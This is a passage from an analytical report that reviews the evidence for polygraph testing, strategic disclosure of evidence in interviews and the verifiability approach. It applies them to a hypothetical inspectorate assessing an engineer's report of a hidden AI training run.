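Iacono and Ben-Shakhar devoted a good part of their review, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), to Ginton's method. By Ginton's account, they applauded the idea but dismissed the results. He replied point by point in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020), accusing them of misunderstanding the data and relying on speculation. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono responded in *Fallacies in the estimation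 of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021). Honts and colleagues, who side with Ginton in the wider dispute, do not claim that the method has solved the problem. Two paired studies are also a small base for a general figure.

Contradictory accounts from an inspection may not suit the paired method, which requires one of the two people to be lying. Suppose an engineer says she has seen the records of an undeclared run, and the site manager says there was no such run. If the engineer has misread the records, both are sincere, and an examiner who passed them both would be right about each. The formula would still count that pair against the test.

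### What the reviews add up to

The American Polygraph Association set up Gougler's committee because it planned to require its members, from 2012, to use techniques with published evidence behind them. The committee pooled 38 studies with 3,723 examinations. On average, 86.9 percent of verdicts were correct, excluding the 12.8 percent of examinations that ended without a verdict. Including those, about 76 percent of examinations ended with a correct verdict. Tests about a single incident were 89.0 percent accurate and tests covering several issues were 85.0 percent accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

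The committee disclosed problems with the evidence for two techniques that had reported accuracy of 99.4 percent, and Gougler and colleagues left both out of the averages. The techniques' developers and owners had written studies of them and had also taken part in those studies. One small study of the first technique had six truthful volunteers. Its researchers dropped one of them for making a false confession and then reported perfect accuracy. For the other technique, the committee at first received only the cases that the scorers had got right.

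The 2021 meta-analysis by Honts, Thurber and Handler is much larger. They set broad criteria, closed their search in July 2018, and included 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions. The pooled correlation was 0.69, with 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments.

The table compares the results. Its last column gives the approximate share of correct verdicts on an even mix of liars and truth tellers, using the conversions already described. Those conversions assume idealized conditions that real studies don't meet, so a difference of two or three points isn't meaningful.

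| Review | Material | Reported result | Correct verdicts, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | 52 laboratory datasets | Median index 0.86 | 78% |
| National Research Council | 7 field datasets | Median index 0.89 | 81% |
| Gougler and colleagues | 38 studies | 86.9% of verdicts right | 87% |
| Honts and colleagues | Experiments | Correlation 0.64 | 82% |
| Honts and colleagues | Field studies | Correlation 0.76 | 88% |

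The polygraph's supporters and critics hardly disagree about what the published studies found. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, who are critics, accept that the test does better than chance. But they argue that its error rate in real use is unknown, that the quality of the research has changed little since 2003, and that supporters misrepresent the National Research Council's report as evidence of 90 percent accuracy.

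Honts and colleagues answer that if experiments and field studies give similar results, experiments must be a reasonable guide to practice. They attribute the better field results to motivation. The correlation was 0.61 in experiments without a reward, 0.65 in experiments with some reward, and 0.76 in field studies, so the test seems to improve as people have more to lose. But the confession problem would also make field studies look better than experiments, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. In their 2019 article, Honts and Thurber had argued that Iacono must be wrong because field studies were not dramatically more accurate than laboratory ones. Two years later the gap was statistically significant, though still modest. The small difference between experiments with and without a reward is better evidence for motivation, since confessions don't affect it.

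In *Effective Policing*, Iacono calls the comparison question test biased against the innocent, a charge that matters especially to honest insiders. Data from Honts and colleagues give this some support. In 11 typical studies, 18.3 percent of innocent people got an inconclusive result, compared with 10 percent of guilty people, and examiners reached the right verdict more often with the guilty.

The harm to innocent people depends on how an agency treats inconclusive results. An FBI supervisor testified in a 2016 criminal case that the bureau puts great weight on not missing liars and treats inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated that under this policy only 17 percent of innocent people the FBI tests would avoid an interrogation. An inspectorate that copied the policy would interrogate most of its honest sources.

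### Who does the research

Many defenders of the test earn money from it. Honts and Handler are licensed examiners who conduct tests and testify about them in court. Handler also edits the American Polygraph Association's journal and works for Converus, a lie-detection company. Thurber declared no conflict of interest. Gougler's committee included the association's president-elect and two past presidents, and its report was meant to help members meet the association's rules.

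Iacono and Ben-Shakhar are university psychologists, but they also have long-standing ties to one side of the dispute. Iacono spent years writing against the comparison question test with David Lykken, and Ben-Shakhar has done much of his research on Lykken's concealed information test. Lykken's group at Minnesota and the comparison question researchers at the University of Utah began arguing in print in 1978. Honts and colleagues point out that researchers on both sides appear in court as experts.

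The National Research Council was more concerned about who funded the research. Much of the American research came from agencies that rely on the polygraph, and the Defense Department's polygraph institute both trained examiners and sponsored studies of their accuracy. The committee heard reports that officials had suppressed findings, forbidden researchers to present their work, or removed them from their posts, but it did not investigate these reports. When it roughly compared studies by funding source, it found no systematic difference in accuracy. That is somewhat reassuring, though the comparison could not include any suppressed studies.

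### Screening staff

A developer or an inspectorate might want to test all of its staff for leaks, but there is much less evidence for this use. The National Research Council found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The polygraph's accuracy index was 0.81. The examiners scored the tests by impression and asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, most of which public records or a urine test could check. More than three quarters of the applicants turned out to have lied about something. Most screening questions are vaguer, and serious offenders are far rarer among ordinary staff, as with the ten spies among 10,000 employees.

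Other studies imitate screening by having some volunteers commit a staged offence and asking everyone general questions. In a 1989 experiment, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty volunteers. A later Defense Department study of its test for espionage and sabotage reported an accuracy index of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a false positive rate of about 22 percent, but its design favoured the test. The researchers told the liars to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. When a truthful volunteer failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation, and if he found one, the researchers might remove that person from the study. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove liars who failed.

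Several of these studies also found that examiners could often tell that a person was lying but not which answer was the lie. The committee thought the examiner's next questions might then be no better aimed than random ones. For example, an AI developer's employee who has sold model files to a rival might react strongly when asked about foreign contacts. If she admits to a dinner with a former colleague from abroad and the examiner accepts this as the explanation, the sale may never come up.

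Gougler and colleagues, whose figure of 85 percent includes tests of this kind, found that every technique in their survey caught liars more often than chance would. They could not say that every technique recognised truthful people better than chance.

### What the examiner expects to see

Numerical scoring is supposed to keep examiners' opinions out of the results. In 1994 Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar tested this by giving ten Israeli police examiners 14 sets of charts that earlier scorers had found inconclusive, and telling them either that the person tested had confessed or that somebody else had. The examiners' scores shifted towards what they had been told. With clearer charts, the shift was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

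In 2009, Shurany, Matte and Stein showed eight cases to 82 examiners from Mexico, the United States and Bulgaria. The first and last cases used the same chart, from a truthful person. One examiner scored the chart as deceptive the first time, when the examiners had no information about the case. Before the second showing, the instructor falsely claimed that a fingerprint from the scene was a 90 percent match, and nine examiners scored the chart as deceptive.

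Krapohl and Dutton tested a wider range of examiners and cases in a study published in the American Polygraph Association's journal in 2018. Examiners who had volunteered through the association scored 15 cases. Krapohl and Dutton told half the examiners that every person had lied, and the other half that every person had told the truth. On average, scores and verdicts shifted towards what the examiners believed, for both clear and ambiguous charts. Some examiners were not affected.

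All three experiments used existing charts, so expectations could change only the scoring. In the research that Vrij cites, they could also change the examinee's reactions. The National Research Council found only one study of whether expectations change reactions. It showed no effect, but its 28 examinations are too few to settle the question.

An inspectorate could easily send the engineer's charts for scoring to a second examiner who knew nothing about her, her employer or the first examiner's decision. Keeping the first examiner uninformed would be harder, since somebody has to write questions about the report. But that examiner doesn't need to know whether colleagues suspect a plant.

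### Deliberate attempts to defeat the test

Nearly all of the accuracy figures come from people who were not trained to defeat the test. The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that some ways of defeating it are fairly easy to learn and had let some liars pass in experiments. It knew of no study in which examiners had systematically tried to detect or prevent these methods, so it could not say how well they would work in practice. It also found that innocent people who try to improve their chances may look more deceptive as a result.

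The committee was most concerned about people backed by an organisation with the motive and means to prepare them for the test. A planted source fits that description, and double agents have passed polygraph tests in real cases. A rival company that forges documents and coaches someone to deliver them can also prepare that person for the examination. A source who made up a story out of a grudge probably has no such help, so the laboratory figures should apply better to her than to a planted source.

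## Experiments on holding back evidence in interviews

A sponsor who prepares a source for a polygraph test can find out roughly what the examiner will do, but it is harder to find out what the inspectorate already knows about the site or the source. Since the early 2000s, psychologists at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden have developed an interview method, called the strategic use of evidence, for people who don't know what the interviewer knows. The interviewer holds back the evidence until the person has given an account, then looks for contradictions between the two, known as statement-evidence inconsistencies.

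### The interview step by step

In *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects to Train Strategic Use of Evidence*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) trained interviewers on an invented case. Police find a suitcase of bomb-making materials buried in a wood outside London, and footage from a London shop shows a man buying an identical suitcase.

Clemens, Knieps and Tekin explain in *Untapped Potential* that police assessing evidence before an interview should ask what it would mean if the suspect contradicted it, and whether he is likely to know they have it. If he denies a shopping trip he made yesterday, he is probably hiding it, but if the trip was three months ago, he may have forgotten it. He may expect a camera in a shop but would not expect one in the woods. The most useful evidence concerns something that a truthful person would remember and that a liar would not expect the police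 to know.

The interviewer then asks for a free account, such as everything the man did that day. Narrower questions follow, covering what the footage shows without revealing it, such as whether he was in London, went into any shops, bought luggage or owns any. These questions also close off innocent explanations in advance. If he says he bought nothing and nobody else uses his bank card, he can't easily claim later that he bought the suitcase for his sister.

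The interviewer discloses the footage only at this point and asks him to explain the difference. He can stick to his story, which contradicts the evidence, or change it to fit, which makes his later statements contradict his earlier ones (a within-statement inconsistency).

The interviewer can disclose even a single piece of evidence in stages, starting with a vague source and a vague claim ("We have information that you visited a shop") and ending with a strong source and a precise claim ("We have footage of you buying this suitcase"). Researchers call the set of possible wordings the evidence framing matrix.

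Clemens and colleagues list three conditions for using the method. The person must be willing to talk, the interviewer must have some evidence, and the person must not know what it is. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025) write in *Scientific Interrogation* that the evidence should also suggest wrongdoing without proving it, because the interview would be unnecessary if the evidence proved that the person was lying.

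### Why liars and truth tellers answer differently

The theory behind the method is that people decide what to reveal partly by guessing what the interviewer already knows. A guilty suspect tends to leave out what he wants to hide when the question is open, and to deny it when the question is direct. If he knows from the start what evidence the police have, he can prepare an innocent explanation. *Interviewing young adolescent suspects* (Lingwood and Bull, 2013) gives the example of a man whose fingerprints are on a knife, and who says he picked it up and moved it to see whether the victim was still alive.

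Truthful people usually have more to fear if the interviewer doesn't get the whole story, so they volunteer it. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues add that they also do so because many people believe the world is fair and honesty will be rewarded, and because they overestimate how easily others can see that they are honest. In a 2004 study, innocent suspects were more likely than guilty ones to give up their right to silence, often because they felt they had nothing to hide.

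Even if the engineer's report is true, she is concealing her name, and she may also be concealing that she copied files or that a colleague helped her. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (2022) lists innocent people who are concealing something else as an exception to the theory. Suppose she saw the records of the run on a Sunday, when she had no permission to be in the building. If asked whether she ever went in at weekends, she might say no, which would contradict the door log. An interviewer who took the contradiction as a sign that her report was false would reject a true report, even though the door log partly supports it.

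*What to reveal and what to conceal* (2021) reports experiments in which guilty suspects revealed or withheld information depending on how much revealing it would harm them. If honest insiders decide the same way, an inspectorate would get fewer misleading denials if it first told the engineer what it will do with the names of people who helped her, and if it avoided evidence about how she got her information.

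### Testing the method with police trainees and officers

In the best-known experiment, Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and two colleagues recruited 82 Swedish police trainees and 82 mock suspects, some of whom lied. One group of trainees learned the method, and the other interviewed however they liked. Each trainee questioned one suspect and then decided whether that person was lying.

The trained interviewers were right 85.4 percent of the time. The untrained ones were right 56.1 percent of the time, close to the 54 percent that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging without aids. Lingwood and Bull give the results for liars and truth tellers separately.

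| | Liars recognised | Truth tellers recognised | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the method | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 55.0% | 57.1% | 56.1% |

The trained group judged liars and truth tellers equally well, so its advantage did not come from being quicker to suspect people. It wrongly judged 15 percent of truth tellers to be lying, compared with 43 percent for the untrained group. Liars questioned by trained interviewers also contradicted the evidence more often, as the theory predicts. But each group had only 41 interviews, and the trained interviewers judged 35 of theirs correctly. With so few interviews, the method's true accuracy in that setting could be anywhere from about 72 to 93 percent.

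The trainees were new to the police and had three pieces of evidence, and the staged event was simple. A later American study recruited 59 working law enforcement officers and trained some of them in the method. Their mock suspects had either staged a security breach or carried out a harmless task. The trained officers were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the others. According to Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues, the study's researchers suggested that experienced officers may gain less because they already have their own way of interviewing.

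This may be so, but the gain from training was 22 percentage points, not far below the Swedish 29. The results differ more in overall accuracy. If the two American groups were about the same size, a score of 65 percent in some thirty interviews is not clearly better than guessing. The 65 percent is also the more relevant figure for an inspectorate, which would probably recruit experienced investigators.

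People who watch an interview judge credibility less accurately than the person who conducts it. In a 2005 experiment by Hartwig, Granhag and others, observers who watched recordings of interviews in which the interviewer had held back the evidence recognised 67.6 percent of the liars but only 53.6 percent of the truth tellers. When Clemens and others tested the method with children aged 12 to 14, observers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when the interviewer had disclosed the evidence at the start. An inspectorate could have a second team review the recording, but it shouldn't expect that team to be right 85 percent of the time.

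### Practising on simulated suspects

Li and colleagues tested whether practice with simulated suspects improves the results. They built two AI suspects with one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and had them omit or deny things until an interviewer cited strong evidence. The 78 interviewers were Chinese volunteers without police training. A third were taught the method, a third were taught it and then practised on both AI suspects with feedback, and a third got no training. Each then interviewed a human volunteer, who was playing a suspect in a bombing case, by video for up to ten minutes.

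| | Liars recognised (of 13) | Truth tellers recognised (of 13) | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9 | 3 | 46.2% |
| Instruction | 10 | 6 | 61.5% |
| Instruction and practice | 10 | 13 | 88.5% |

Practice made the interviewers better at recognising truth tellers but not at catching liars, although both simulated suspects were liars. Untrained interviewers had called most of the truth tellers liars. An inspectorate worried about turning away honest engineers would value that gain, if it is real.

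The size of the gain from training is open to doubt. The difference between practice and instruction alone fell just short of statistical significance. Trained interviewers had to pass a test on the method the day before taking part, while the untrained group took no test, so the trained groups may have been more able or more careful from the start. Li and colleagues expected the gain to come from more staged disclosure or more attention to contradictions, but their analysis supported neither explanation. The practice group used staged disclosure slightly less than the group with instruction alone.

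As the theory predicted, liars interviewed by the practice group contradicted the evidence more often than truth tellers did, with averages of 4.5 and 0.15 contradictions per interview. With untrained interviewers the averages were 1.5 and 0.4, and the difference was not statistically significant. The coding favoured the method somewhat because it counted answers such as "I can't remember exactly" as contradictions, although an engineer who says that she can't remember a date may be telling the truth.

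### How large is the difference?

Hartwig, Granhag and Timothy Luke published a meta-analysis of the early experiments in 2014. Clemens and colleagues cite it for the finding that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones when interviewers use the method. Brimbal and Luke later estimated the size of that difference, which *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* quotes as d = 1.83 (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.32).

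The d of 1.83 is about twice the 0.93 that Hartwig and Bond found for formulas built on ordinary behaviour. If contradictions followed bell curves of equal width, it would mean an accuracy index of 0.90 and 82 percent correct on an even mix of liars and truth tellers. The percentage correct would be 75 and 88 at the ends of the interval. These conversions are rough because most truth tellers have no contradictions, so the counts don't follow bell curves. By these estimates, the method is about as accurate as the polygraph in the laboratory, and it needs no equipment.

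Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, updated the 2014 analysis and confirmed that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones. They also found signs of small-study effects, meaning that smaller experiments tended to report larger differences. This often happens because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which makes the published average too high. They advise considerable caution about the size of some effects, and the figure of 1.83 is likely an overestimate.

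A single experiment can also come out well below it. Lingwood and Bull had 54 children aged 12 to 14 move a briefcase off a box to post a piece of paper into the box. Half the children also opened the briefcase and looked inside, which they later had to deny. The interviewer's two pieces of evidence, a witness and fingerprints on the briefcase, therefore applied to the innocent children as well. Liars contradicted this evidence more than truth tellers did, with a d of 0.98, or about 69 percent correct by the same conversion.

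### Early, late or gradual disclosure

Traditional police interviews often began with the evidence. Oleszkiewicz and Watson found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, warns that trying to overwhelm people with evidence early often produces unreliable statements and makes it easier to lie convincingly.

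The newest experiment on timing supports late disclosure. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024), Polman, Luther and colleagues interviewed 101 volunteers by video, who all played a guilty thief. Late disclosure led to more contradictions of both kinds and did no measurable harm to rapport, but it did not draw out more new information. The strength of the evidence made no clear difference, though the volunteers did not consistently see the strong evidence as stronger, so the experiment hardly tested that question. Because the study had no innocent suspects, it can't show whether late disclosure also leads to more contradictions from truthful people.

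It is less clear whether gradual disclosure is better than late disclosure. Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, compared early disclosure, late disclosure and disclosure in stages of increasing strength and precision. Their 195 volunteers played guilty or innocent suspects in a theft, and disclosure in stages produced strong cues to deception. In England, Coral Dando and Ray Bull trained very experienced detectives to disclose evidence early, late or gradually. The suspects had played a game as either builders, who built a section of an Olympic stadium, or terrorists, who also built it but later blew it up. The detectives judged the suspects most accurately when they disclosed the evidence gradually, and those who had played terrorists said this kind of interview was the hardest to cope with.

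Gradual disclosure can also encourage people to reveal things the interviewer doesn't know. In *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach*, 300 volunteers imagined they belonged to a radical group investigating wrongdoing at a university. They carried out three acts of espionage, such as stealing documents or collecting a hidden recorder. The interviewer had evidence about only two of the acts. When he pointed out every contradiction immediately, without accusing anyone, the volunteers revealed more new information than when he only asked direct questions. They seem to have inferred that he knew more than he was saying. Lina Nyström developed the approach further in later doctoral experiments, described in the University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*.

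An inspectorate could use this to find out who sent a planted source. The same pressure might lead an honest engineer to name a colleague she is protecting, because she believes the inspectors already know about him.

### Testing the evidence as well as the person

The evidence in these experiments is always accurate, because the experimenters created it. In real investigations, a witness may identify the wrong person, or a camera's clock may be an hour slow. *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure* (Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues, 2023) proposes disclosing evidence for a different purpose, to find out how reliable it is.

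In an article for CREST, Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and the retired detective Matthew Jones illustrate the technique with an envelope stolen from a mailroom. The interviewer starts far from the scene, with "We have information that you were on the second floor." He then moves closer, to the mailroom and then the mailbox, before turning to footage of the suspect holding an envelope on the stairs. He is just as careful in describing the source, saying "someone matching your description" if that is all the witness reported. At each stage he asks the suspect for an explanation and seriously considers whether it could mean the evidence is misleading.

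Oleszkiewicz and colleagues tested a two-day course by having American investigators interview a mock suspect before and after it. After the course, the investigators bluffed less about evidence, made fewer accusations and asked fewer leading questions. They also obtained more statements that reliably contradicted the evidence, and were less likely to contaminate an admission by giving away the facts in it. Because the study compared the same people before and after the course, it can't separate the effect of the training from that of a second attempt. It also measured how the investigators behaved, so an inspectorate can't use it to estimate how often they would judge a source correctly.

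Still, the approach suits the inspectorate better than one designed only to catch liars. The inspectorate needs to know whether the run exists more than it needs to judge the engineer's character, and a contradiction between her account and a delivery record may mean that the record is false.

### What the inspectorate could hold back

The method is best suited to cases where the engineer might lie about herself. Suppose she has given her name, and a friendly government has passed on a hotel record showing that she stayed in Lisbon in March. The inspectors suspect that she met an agent of a rival company there. The inspector asks what she did that spring, then whether she traveled abroad, and then whether she talked to anyone outside her company about the site. If she went to see her sister, she will probably say so, which she could not do in a concealed information test. If she says she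 did not leave the country, the inspector can say that he has information about a trip to Portugal, then name the city, and then show her the record.

If an informant stays anonymous, the inspectorate can't look up her movements, so it has to rely on evidence about the site. This might include satellite images, building plans, shipping records for AI chips, or figures from the electricity company. The inspector would first ask her to describe the site and how she came to work there, then ask where the machines stand, when they arrived and whether anything had to be shut down for lack of power. He would not ask "Did a large delivery arrive in April?", because that would give her the answer.

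But the theory predicts less about a planted source than about a thief, who contradicts the evidence because he wants to hide what it shows. A planted source wants the inspectors to believe in the run, so she has reason to volunteer details about the machines. She will contradict the evidence only where her briefing was wrong, or where it was incomplete and she guesses wrong. The interview then tests her knowledge, and the effect sizes from mock suspects, who were concealing their own acts, are weak evidence of how well it would work.

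An honest engineer may fail such a test too, because she knows only her part of the site. Someone who writes training software may never have seen a delivery and may not know how much power the building uses. So the inspector has to find out what she could know before treating a wrong answer as a contradiction.

| Evidence held back | Would an honest engineer know it? | Could a sponsor know it? | How could it mislead? |
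|---|---|---|---|
| Site layout | Yes, for the parts where she works | The outside, from satellite images; the inside, only with help | The developer may have rebuilt since the plans were drawn |
| Chip deliveries | Only if her work involves the machines | Perhaps, through suppliers | The developer may have moved the chips or falsified the papers |
| Power use | Perhaps a rough idea | Probably harder to obtain | One meter may cover several buildings |

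This method requires independent evidence, and the inspectorate may have little if it learned of the site from the engineer's message. It may need to collect some first, leaving her waiting for weeks. If the evidence were strong enough to settle whether the run exists, her interview would be unnecessary for that purpose. The method is useful when the inspectorate knows a good deal about the site but can't tell what the machines are doing. Even then, a perfect match between her account and the evidence would show only that she knows the site.

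### A sponsor who knows the same things

The inspectorate also has to judge what a sponsor could have learned. A rival company can buy the same satellite images and may use the same chip suppliers. If it briefs a planted source on both, she will match the evidence as well as an honest engineer would. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an honest engineer would contradict a given piece of evidence 5 percent of the time and an unbriefed planted source 50 percent of the time. A contradiction would then be ten times as likely from the planted source. If a briefing cut her rate to 10 percent, a contradiction would be only twice as likely. The inspector should therefore hold back the details that are hardest to learn from outside, such as which door staff use or what broke down in May.

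Sources can also read about the method. *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) describes an experiment in which some guilty suspects learned beforehand what tactics the interviewer was likely to use. They were more forthcoming than other guilty suspects but still less so than innocent ones, which is mildly reassuring because they had something to hide. A planted source who knows the method can be forthcoming about everything except her sponsor, so questions about the site would be much less useful for exposing her, though questions about her own contacts would still be of some use.

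Showing a source the evidence can reveal how it was obtained, a risk that hardly matters in an ordinary theft case. A hostile state might send a source mainly to discover how the inspectorate watches a site. When the inspector shows her the delivery record at the end of the interview, she and whoever sent her learn that the inspectorate can obtain such records. The inspector can compare her account with the evidence without disclosing anything, but an honest engineer needs a chance to explain contradictions. Staged disclosure is a reasonable compromise. The inspector can say "Some of what we know about the deliveries doesn't fit" and ask her to go over them again, without revealing the dates or where they came from.

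### When the evidence is wrong

A truthful engineer will contradict false evidence, and false evidence is likely when a developer has hidden a training run. The developer may also have declared the wrong floor plan, sent the chips through another company or understated its power use. If the inspectorate checks the engineer's account against the developer's declarations, it will find contradictions because she is telling the truth.

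With the same invented figures and a source who has not been briefed, suppose that one piece of evidence in five is wrong and that the honest engineer contradicts wrong evidence 90 percent of the time. She then contradicts the evidence in 22 percent of cases instead of 5. If the planted source still does so half the time, the planted source is only a little over twice as likely as the engineer to contradict the evidence, compared with ten times as likely when all the evidence was accurate.

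Records from the developer should not count as independent evidence, and neither should a tip that could have come from whoever sponsored the engineer's report. When the engineer's account conflicts with an outside record, the inspector should check the record as well as the engineer. If she says the machines arrived in two batches but the shipping papers show one, the inspector might find the missing delivery in a second supplier's papers, which would matter more than any judgment of whether she seemed honest.

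## Experiments on checkable details and other features of statements

The strategic use of evidence works only if the inspectors already know something about the site or the source. If they have only the engineer's message, they can ask her for evidence and see whether she offers anything they could check. Vrij, the polygraph critic, developed the verifiability approach from this idea with Galit Nahari and Ronald Fisher. It judges an account by how many of its details an investigator could check.

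According to the theory, liars want to give plenty of detail because they know that people tend to believe detailed accounts. But every false detail gives an investigator something to disprove. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* says that liars get around this by giving details that nobody can check. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, give the example of a smoker who says that a rabbit startled him in the park and made him drop his last cigarette on the wet grass, a vivid story that nobody can disprove.

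### How coders score a statement

Coders work from a written statement or a transcript. They first mark every piece of information about what the person did or perceived, where things were, and when events happened. Thoughts and emotions don't count. Then they decide whether an investigator could, in principle, check each detail. A detail is checkable if the person did the thing with or in front of someone identifiable, or if it left a record such as a card payment, a phone call, a computer login or camera footage. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus.

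A detail can be checkable even if the statement doesn't name the witness. In a worked example by Verschuere and colleagues, a student says that the person at a cafeteria counter told him his sandwich would take five minutes. The coders count this as checkable because the time and place would identify the person.

Suppose the engineer had sent the inspectorate one of two passages. In the first she names a colleague: "On 3 March I badged into Hall 2 with Priya Nair. She showed me a job on the wall screen that was using every chip in the hall. I lay awake at home that night, worried." In the second she names nobody: "One evening last spring I walked past one of the halls. The fans were roaring and warm air was coming under the door. Through the glass I saw a screen on the far wall showing one enormous job. I was frightened."

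| Details in the passage naming Nair | Checkable through | Details in the passage naming nobody (none checkable) |
|---|---|---|
| On 3 March | Door log | One evening last spring |
| I badged in | Door log | I walked |
| Hall 2 | Door log | Past one of the halls |
| With Priya Nair | Nair | Fans roaring |
| On the wall screen | Nair | Warm air |
| She showed me one job | Nair | Under the door |
| Using every chip in the hall | Nair, job records | Through the glass |
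| At home | Nothing | I saw a screen |
| That night | Nothing | On the far wall |
| I lay awake | Nothing | One enormous job |

Each passage has ten details, so a coder who looked only at richness would rate them equal, but one has seven checkable details and the other has none. Another coder might divide "On 3 March I badged in" into details differently, but coders who train together mostly agree. After two hours of training, the two who scored the statements for Verschuere and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.93 for checkable details, where 1 is perfect.

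Jupe, Vrij and colleagues used a simpler count in *Fading Lies*, recording only whether a statement contained any identifiable witness and any digital record. The passage naming Nair has both, and the other has neither. An interviewer could probably keep track of this while listening.

The passage that names nobody may still be honest. The theory assumes that people avoid checkable details because they fear being caught in a lie, but an honest engineer who wants to stay anonymous may leave out the date, the door log and her colleague because any of them could identify her. In the experiments, truthful people mostly described harmless errands and had little reason to hide any details.

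### Telling people that someone will check

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) collected written statements from 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent volunteers at an Israeli university. The criminals had stolen an exam, and everyone claimed to have spent the time on ordinary campus business. Before writing, half of the volunteers learned that the reader would look at whether their details could be checked, a warning researchers call the information protocol.

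The warning led truth tellers to give more checkable details but had no such effect on liars. Among those warned, truth tellers averaged 17.9 checkable details and liars 7.0. The effect size was 1.14, which corresponds to classifying about 72 percent of people correctly in an even mix of liars and truth tellers. Nahari and colleagues concluded that the approach is less vulnerable to countermeasures than other lie detection tools, because explaining it to people made it work better. That would suit an inspectorate, which could publish its method. But the mock criminals were volunteers with no sponsor to prepare them.

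Verschuere and colleagues repeated the part of the experiment with the warning in the Netherlands, with 38 truth tellers and 34 liars. They published their hypotheses, coding rules and planned analysis before collecting data, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the best result. Truth tellers averaged 7.2 checkable details and liars 3.8. The effect size was 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.98), which corresponds to classifying about 60 percent of people correctly.

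Verschuere and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the replication a success if it found a statistically significant difference in the same direction. It did, but the effect was less than half the original size. The Dutch truth tellers may have had less to report because they had to account for 15 minutes instead of 30. Only 46 percent of all participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details. The effect among them was 0.64, but the group was too small to show that this belief made the difference. Verschuere and colleagues also note that effects commonly shrink by about half when independent teams repeat an experiment. Their study is a better guide than the original because more people received the warning and the rules were fixed in advance. It can't show whether the warning helps, since it had no group without the warning.

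Jupe and colleagues gave the liars more time before the interview. The 64 liars took a key from a mailbox, logged into a computer and emailed a secret file, while the 78 truth tellers spent half an hour as they pleased. Straight afterwards, some participants received the usual warning, some received it and also heard that the interviewer might ask further questions about the checkable details, and some received no warning. All of them returned for an interview seven days later.

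The total number of checkable details no longer separated liars from truth tellers. Truth tellers mentioned more digital records, but liars mentioned more witnesses. Neither version of the warning widened the gap between the two groups. Jupe and colleagues suggest that claiming a friend was there is easier than faking a digital trace, and they cite research showing that people often give false alibis for someone they believe innocent. They can't say that the delay caused the change, because nobody in the experiment was interviewed on the same day. Still, a planted source has more than a week to prepare, and her sponsor can provide someone to back up her story.

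### What raises and lowers the effect

Two meta-analyses from 2021 found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, pooled 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found a g of 0.42. (The measure g is d with a small correction for sample size.) *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found a d of 0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. These effects correspond to classifying about 58 and 60 percent of statements correctly, with an interval of 55 to 64 percent for the second.

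The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the literature on the method was small and the two teams must have pooled many of the same studies. Vrij and Nahari, who developed the method, were two of the four researchers behind the figure of 0.42. The evidence supports only half of the theory. Liars hold back details that investigators could check, but neither meta-analysis found that they make up for it by giving more uncheckable details than truth tellers do.

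Palena and colleagues found that the information protocol made a difference. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), gives an effect of 0.80 for studies that used the protocol, which would mean about 66 percent correct. But the Dutch replication used it and found an effect of 0.50, and Jupe and colleagues found that it did not help, so an inspectorate should expect less than 0.80.

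*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found a substantially larger effect when the statement was a suspect's alibi. This makes sense, because a truthful suspect was somewhere else and can say who saw him, while a guilty one has to invent his movements. The engineer's claim that she was in Hall 2 on 3 March resembles an alibi, because a source who had never entered the building would have to invent the visit. Her claim about what the computers were doing does not resemble an alibi in this way.

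Palena and colleagues also found that the effect depended on whether the statement described an event. For the share of details that were checkable, it also depended on the medium in which people gave their statement. An earlier study by Jupe and others found no difference between people who lied about their occupation and people who told the truth, although the researchers had not collected the data with this method in mind. The method may therefore be weakest on a question an inspectorate would often need to ask, which is whether the engineer really works for the developer.

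The effect was smaller in studies that offered people an incentive to appear credible. This is discouraging because real insiders have far more at stake than volunteers. In the Dutch replication, the incentive was a place in a draw for 35 euros. However, the finding comes from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways, and nobody knows how a very strong motive would affect the result.

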